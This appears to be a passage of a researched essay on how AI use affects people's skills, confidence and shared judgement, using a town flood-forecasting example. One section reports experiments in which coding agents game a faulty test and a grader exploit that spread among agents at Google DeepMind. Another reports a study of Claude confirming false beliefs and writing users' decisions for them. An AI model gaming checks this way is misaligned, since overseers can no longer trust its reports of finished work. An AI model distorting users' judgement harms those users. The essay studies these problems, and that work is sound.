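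Students asking for answers can't easily explain the whole fall in the Maryland scores, because so few of them used the assistant. If it had affected only its users, each would have had to lose about 28 points to lower the average by 4.1. Having the assistant available may have changed courses in other ways, for instance by reducing visits to instructors, or the instructors in the two groups may have differed. The 4.1-point fall comes from comparing sections of the same courses. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 2.9 points and could be due to chance.

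A much larger trial supports the view that design matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors, simulations and role-playing exercises. Most instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before receiving answers. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial shows the value of well-designed AI over whatever students already used, but provides little evidence about how it compares with no AI.

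Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. But the Maryland instructors also chose the material for their assistants, so control over content is evidently not enough. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best. The researchers also left out ten sets of results because students might have used AI in the exams, which was sensible but not planned in advance.

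Other experiments show that AI teaching needn't harm learning. At Harvard, 194 physics students each had one lesson with an AI tutor and one in class. Their median score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, according to Playtech. The AI tutor led them through problems in stages and responded to their work. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from a graduate admissions test. These experiments measured learning soon after teaching, but the engineer's skill would have to last for years.

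### Confidence without competence

Koch argues that when people use AI, their performance no longer shows how well they understand what they are doing, and that they judge themselves by their performance. An engineer whose judgement has weakened may therefore not notice, and may confidently approve a bad prediction instead of asking a colleague for help.

The main evidence is two experiments that Fernandes and colleagues published in 2026, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems from a law school admissions test. In the first experiment, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the normal level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared. Koch therefore rejects the popular claim that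 AI simply strengthens the effect.

These participants were estimating scores they had achieved with AI, so the experiments don't show whether they misjudged what they could do alone. Two other experiments come closer to testing this. In one that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and the change lasted after the AI was removed. In the other, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor allowed some students to use AI for a semester. Those students felt more confident and thought they understood the concepts better, but did no better on supervised exams.

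Making people less confident wouldn't necessarily help. In a survey of 319 office and professional workers that Koch cites, people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. The engineer needs confidence that comes from seeing their unaided predictions succeed or fail.

### Handing over personal judgements

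People can also stop exercising their judgement about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They distinguished three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion leaves a user with less accurate beliefs. For example, Claude might confirm someone's theory that they have a rare disease.
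- Value judgement distortion leads a user to make judgements that don't reflect their own values. Claude might declare a partner "toxic" without asking what the user wants from the relationship.
- Action distortion leads a user to act against their values, for example by sending a relative a message that Claude wrote and that doesn't express what they feel.

Anthropic reported the potential for severe reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and severe action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind.

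The researchers used another AI model to remove purely technical conversations and rate the rest from "none" to "severe". They checked the model's ratings against human ratings. But such rare events are hard to count accurately. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases of severe reality distortion. The model may also have missed real cases.

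The ratings also cover only the potential for harm, because the model rated single conversations and usually had no information about what users valued, what they believed before or what they did next. Some users did report acting on the advice, and some who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study didn't test anyone's skills, so it can't show whether these users had become worse at making their own decisions, but it does show that some people repeatedly asked Claude to make decisions for them. In one pattern, users requested romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and sent them with little or no change.

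Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or on Claude's scripts, but users who seemed to have adopted and acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Still, the pattern suggests a risk for companies that train models on immediate approval, since users may reward advice that weakens their judgement. In the same ratings data, conversations with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why.

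### When losing a skill costs little

Many useful tools have replaced human skills. Few people now do long division by hand or navigate by the stars, and most are better off with calculators and satellite maps. Sharma and colleagues make the same point, and say that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. Greg Kestin, who built the Harvard tutor, would let students use AI in exams "like their calculator", according to Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025).

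This reply is right about many skills. Losing a skill lowers average accuracy by roughly the share of cases in which people have to work alone, multiplied by the fall in their unaided accuracy. Suppose the town's AI is right 95% of the time but unavailable for 1% of predictions, and the engineer's unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. Average accuracy over all predictions then falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The AI's 25-point advantage on the other 99% far outweighs this loss, and the engineer can use the time saved to repair drains.

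The calculation changes if the AI tends to fail when the town most needs it. A storm severe enough to flood the harbour might also cut the power, so the 1% of the time when the AI is unavailable could include the worst storm of the decade. Somebody would then have to decide which streets to evacuate without it. The town could reduce this risk with a backup generator or a second system, which may be cheaper than maintaining an engineer's skills.

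Losing a skill matters when a person's job is to check the tool. Suppose a town's AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 predictions. An engineer who catches 60% of them leaves 20, while one who has lost practice and catches 20% leaves 40. Both engineers approve most predictions, so the town may not notice the difference until a missed mistake leads to a flooded street. Berger and colleagues call this a paradox of AI advice, because people keep the final say but can lose the ability to use it well.

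A more accurate AI makes the problem harder, because the engineer sees fewer mistakes to learn from. An AI that is 95% accurate makes one mistake in every 20 predictions, but one that is 99.9% accurate makes only one in 1,000. At some point checking may cost more than it saves, and the town should then stop. But as long as the town relies on the engineer as a safeguard, it should give them chances to practise. Otherwise it would pay for the check without getting much of the protection.

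The comparison with calculators also assumes that people know the tool is reliable. Enough people can still do arithmetic to check a calculator, but nobody can check in the same way whether an AI is right about how much the marsh matters. If the councillors lost the habit of thinking about such questions, they couldn't rely on the AI's record, because it has no record on them. They would also be less able to notice if its advice stopped reflecting what the residents care about.

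### Keeping skills over months and years

One remedy is to attempt a problem before asking the AI. Most of the instructors in the trial at 19 universities used this rule, but the trial didn't test it separately. A more direct experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 students prepare for an economics exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor throughout, or with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. According to the summary *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

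This counts against making learners wait for help in every case. A student confused by the first page may waste an hour without help. But reading a chapter is different from solving a problem, and the students prepared for a single exam, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an engineer who, for five years, never made a prediction before seeing the AI's. The rule probably makes most sense for people who already know enough to make a serious attempt.

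Tools that ask questions are another possibility, and the results from Sierra Leone are encouraging. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, tested such a tool with 270 school students, who considered how a community should respond to climate change, a problem much like the town's. One group worked with an AI that asked for evidence, raised objections and refused to make the decision. Another had similar questions on paper, and a third had ordinary lessons. The AI group's reasoning improved most, followed by the group with printed questions.

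Students who checked the AI's claims against sources more often also improved more, but this may be because more able or motivated students checked more. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each group, so differences between classes or teachers could explain part of the gains. A council could use the printed questions at almost no cost. An AI that questions people may be hard to sell if they prefer one that tells them what to do, as some of Claude's users do.

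Using AI intermittently may not be enough to preserve a skill, since detection fell at the Polish centres, which already used it that way. If the cause was a lapse of attention, working without AI on some days didn't prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, as in Norway, but no study has compared the two schedules. Patients examined during those periods may also lose whatever benefit AI provides.

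People can practise a skill separately from the decisions that matter. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a university probability course that stopped grading homework, which students can now hand to an AI, and instead graded students on their performance in small-group tutorials. These students learned more than those who had graded homework and optional classes. Some of the gain may have come from extra study time, because many students in the comparison group could skip their classes. The engineer could likewise make practice predictions about past storms and explain them to a colleague.

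The town can also build practice into ordinary work by using the hybrid confirmation tree or by having the engineer record a prediction before seeing the AI's. Recording predictions takes time but, unlike switching the AI off, needn't make any decision less accurate. No long-term study has shown that recording predictions preserves skill, but the records provide the data needed to find out.

The town would need about 360 independent, unaided predictions by the engineer from before it adopted the AI, and another 360 from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%. Predictions for streets that flood in the same storm aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. The town should start recording the engineer's predictions before it buys the system, because nobody can measure the engineer's original skill after it has declined.

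## Shared errors and the loss of diversity across a population

Suppose the town's engineer stays in practice, but every resident starts asking the same AI system about floods. The town's combined judgement may become less accurate even if each resident's improves, because the residents' mistakes are now too alike to cancel out.

### How individual gains become a group loss

Suppose n residents estimate the height of the next storm surge. None is biased, each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two residents have a correlation of r. Squaring the sum of their errors gives n terms that average σ² and n(n − 1) terms that average rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

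variance of the average = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As more people join, the second part shrinks towards zero, but rσ² remains.

If 100 residents make independent estimates, the variance of their average is 0.01σ², where σ² is the variance of each resident's error. If each resident typically misses by 50 centimetres, their average typically misses by 5. Now suppose they all consult the same AI, which cuts each person's variance by 20% but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.3. Each resident's typical miss falls to 45 centimetres, but the variance of the average rises to 0.8σ² × (0.3 + 0.7/100), or about 0.25σ², and its typical miss grows to 25 centimetres.

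Real crowds have less accuracy to lose, because their members already share some errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. If the correlation between the residents' errors started at 0.2, the variance of their average was already 0.208σ², and the AI increases it by only 18%. The variance would have fallen if the AI had raised the correlation to less than about 0.25.

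A sufficiently accurate AI can also make up for the lost diversity. If all the residents copied a system with an error variance of 0.1σ², they would all make the same error, but their average would still be more accurate than before. Shared errors are therefore most harmful when the AI is less accurate than the group, or when nobody can tell whether it is.

### Whether AI advice has made groups worse

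Experiments have found this kind of loss, but not consistently. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. In *AI-augmented predictions*, language-model assistants improved people's forecasts without consistently reducing diversity or harming the crowd's accuracy.

Spiro looked for AI influence on Metaculus forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models later predicted, but Spiro could explain this by the crowd's movement towards the truth. This is only weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its later forecasts also began in February 2023, when probably few forecasters had had time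 to start relying on ChatGPT.

AI can also narrow the range of ideas that people produce. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made individual pieces of creative writing better but more alike. Li and colleagues' own word-guessing study shows how a mixed group can avoid some of this narrowing.

Players had to find a hidden word, such as "compass", using scores that showed how close each guess was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess from the previous round. In mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average of the best scores in each round and the share of guesses in a game that were different words.

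| Players | Average best score | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |

Groups of only people also scored lower than the mixed groups overall, although they caught up in the last two rounds. In AI-only groups, Gemini stayed close to the previous player's best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People searched more widely when they started from a poor guess. Gemini's scores improved when it played with people, while people's scores hardly changed, so people seem to have helped mainly by moving the search to new areas. Making Gemini's output more random did not have the same effect.

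People who played all ten rounds by themselves used the greatest variety of words (86%) but did worse than people who passed on their best guesses, so diversity alone was not enough. Players could also see immediately which guesses were good. A council discussing the value of the marsh gets no such feedback, so it might collect many different ideas and still choose a bad one. Newer models may search more widely than the two in this study.

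### How alike AI systems err

Different AI systems make many of the same mistakes, so residents who consult different systems may still go wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

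Some of this agreement may not come from anything the models share, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers. But models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even across companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this loss in a panel of nine AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for the variance of an average, n judges with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which for this panel is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

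A majority vote can be worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. The study attributes this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also contributed.

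Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single source, but the correlation exaggerates how much they share. Two people who always forecast 50% would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would depend only on the outcome. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. This is clearer evidence of a shared fault, and averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove it.

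Shared errors can also cause the same people to be rejected everywhere they apply. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but if one model misjudged an applicant, the next was unlikely to assess that applicant more fairly.

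### Feedback over time

Shared errors may grow because people adopt AI answers, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Suppose 20% of residents want to keep the marsh, and the AI always repeats the majority view. If 30% of the remaining minority adopt the AI's answer in each round, their share falls to 14%, then 9.8%, and to 3.4% after five rounds. No one has learned anything new about the marsh, but the next model's training data will contain few texts that defend it.

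Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a formal model of such a loop. Lock-in means that some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In the model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate a fixed quantity, such as the average height of winter surges. Each round has three steps:

1. The AI and every person take a new measurement and add it to their own earlier ones. The measurements are unbiased and have independent errors.
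2. The AI adds each person's overall belief from the previous round to its own evidence, counting it at a fraction λ₁ of that person's confidence.
3. Each person adds the AI's overall belief from the previous round to their own measurements, counting it at a fraction λ₂ of the AI's confidence.

People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. One unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ to each person's confidence. The AI then adds a fraction λ₁ of each person's increase to its own confidence, so with N − 1 people, the original unit comes back as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

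If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh earlier ones and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The earliest measurements then dominate, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people, the number is 1 when both fractions are 0.1. If both are 0.2, it is 4, so the recycled confidence quadruples each time it goes round.

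This result is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the model counts any error, however small, as a false belief. 100 people with unbiased measurements may settle on a value very close to the truth, though they lose the ability to correct it. The threshold also depends on the AI adding up everybody's confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on people could prevent lock-in.

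The researchers tested this idea with 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised the group's opinions. Opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme. But the researchers gave the simulated people no new evidence and set how much those people trusted the authority, so the result shows only that such a loop can narrow opinion.

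Qiu and colleagues also studied about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. On their main measure, the diversity of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics or religion took a downward turn at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. But over the whole period, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. People may have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing what they believed.

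Knowledge could also decline because people stop gathering evidence. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which the same effort produces both specific and general knowledge. An engineer who inspects Mill Lane before a storm learns whether that street will flood, and also learns something about drains that other engineers can use. If an AI predicts the flood, the engineer has less reason to inspect the street, and without the inspection other engineers learn less about drains. As general knowledge shrinks, inspections also become less useful because their results are harder to interpret.

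In the model, this can continue until no general knowledge remains, but only if the AI is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their effort in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) says summaries of the model often omit this condition. If AI systems can produce some new knowledge without people, the decline stops before general knowledge reaches zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as evidence that people are contributing less. This fits the model, but the missing questions may mostly have been routine. The model also implies that deliberately making AI advice less precise could help society in the long run. That would be hard to justify to people harmed by imprecise advice, such as someone whose house flooded because a warning was vague. In the model, better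 sharing of what people learn also helps, and it doesn't require making advice less precise.

Model collapse is a related problem in which models lose diversity and accuracy through training on earlier models' output. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe it as a social dilemma in which each person gains by using AI, but widespread use may degrade the systems everyone relies on.

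### When fewer people know the reasons

A population can hold correct beliefs and still lose the ability to check them. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes understanding the reasons for a belief from relying on a source that is usually right. People need to do both, because nobody can master every subject. But if everybody relies on the same source, there may be nobody left who can explain why a belief is true or notice when the reasons for it no longer apply. Hila argues that reliable AI makes this more likely by giving each person less reason to seek understanding.

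The way AI presents information may add to the problem. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, while a language model combines its sources into one fluent answer. A resident who reads only that answer may never learn that hydrologists disagree about the barrier.

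These accounts are arguments rather than measurements, and people have always relied on experts they couldn't check. The town might manage well with a dozen people who understood flood barriers, as long as they had learned from different sources, but it would be much more vulnerable if all twelve had learned from the same AI.

### Groups with many AI members

AI agents can also influence one another, as the AI representatives on Habermolt might when they read one another's opinions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads. The agents wrote programs, but one of the tests that checked each program was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fit it, which the instructions forbade. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

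Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission to cheat, while the code itself showed them a method that worked.

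Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After one planted agent cheated, the share of cheats among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12%.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind that began without a planted cheat. A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through the group's shared library, and the agents used it to get the other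 34 marked as solved.

These cases show that tests of single agents can be a poor guide to how groups behave. A town that tested its residents' representatives separately might expect seven in 100 to cheat, then find that more than 90 did after seeing cheating succeed once. But breaking a rule is different from holding a false belief, so the cases don't show how quickly a mistake about the barrier would spread.

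### Keeping mistakes apart

The most direct remedy is to collect people's views before they see the AI's. Suppose 100 residents make estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, and the AI is as accurate as one resident and makes independent errors. A resident who consults the AI gets the best estimate by weighting its answer and their own equally. If the town instead averages the residents' unaided estimates first, it should give the AI a weight of about 17%. The table shows the typical errors.

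| Procedure | Each resident | Town |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 cm | 23 cm |
| Residents consult the AI, then the town averages their estimates | 35 cm | 27 cm |
| The town averages unaided estimates, then adds the AI's | 50 cm | 21 cm |

Both procedures use the same AI, but it improves the town's estimate only when the town adds the AI's estimate after collecting residents' unaided ones. However, collecting those first protects residents' independence on only one question. People who have learned about floods from the same AI for years may share its mistakes even if they don't consult it that day.

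Using several AI systems helps if they make different mistakes. At the correlation of 0.391 in the nine-judge panel, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The town should therefore choose systems by comparing their errors on past floods, not by picking ones from different companies. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that mixing models affected a group's results mainly by giving it more distinct starting answers.

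Specialised AI systems may also preserve more diversity. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one topic. In the same model, an AI that updates too quickly on people's beliefs can't reliably improve learning, which gives developers a reason to slow those updates.

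The town should also record disagreements. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. If a panel this accurate rarely split, its members would probably be making the same errors, unless some questions were much easier than others.

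The size of a split also helps show how reliable the majority is. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, and 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. But in the nine-judge panel, where errors were shared, the judges were either all right or all wrong on 341 items, and they were all wrong on 15% of those.

Showing disagreement can confuse people and lower their confidence, as conflicting advice did in research cited by *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). The council could reduce the confusion by reporting how often past majorities of the same size were right. It could also publish the minority's reasons, because a lone dissenter may be the only adviser who knows about the failed pump.

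Tracing sources reduces the double counting that leads to lock-in. If three reports to the council all rely on the same AI summary, the council should treat them as one piece of evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes technical systems that record where information comes from. An AI can list the documents it looked up for an answer, but it can't list every text that influenced it in training, so some shared origins will stay hidden. The town can trace its own records more easily. If it marks which statements residents made before consulting an AI, later councils and developers will be able to tell independent evidence from repetition.
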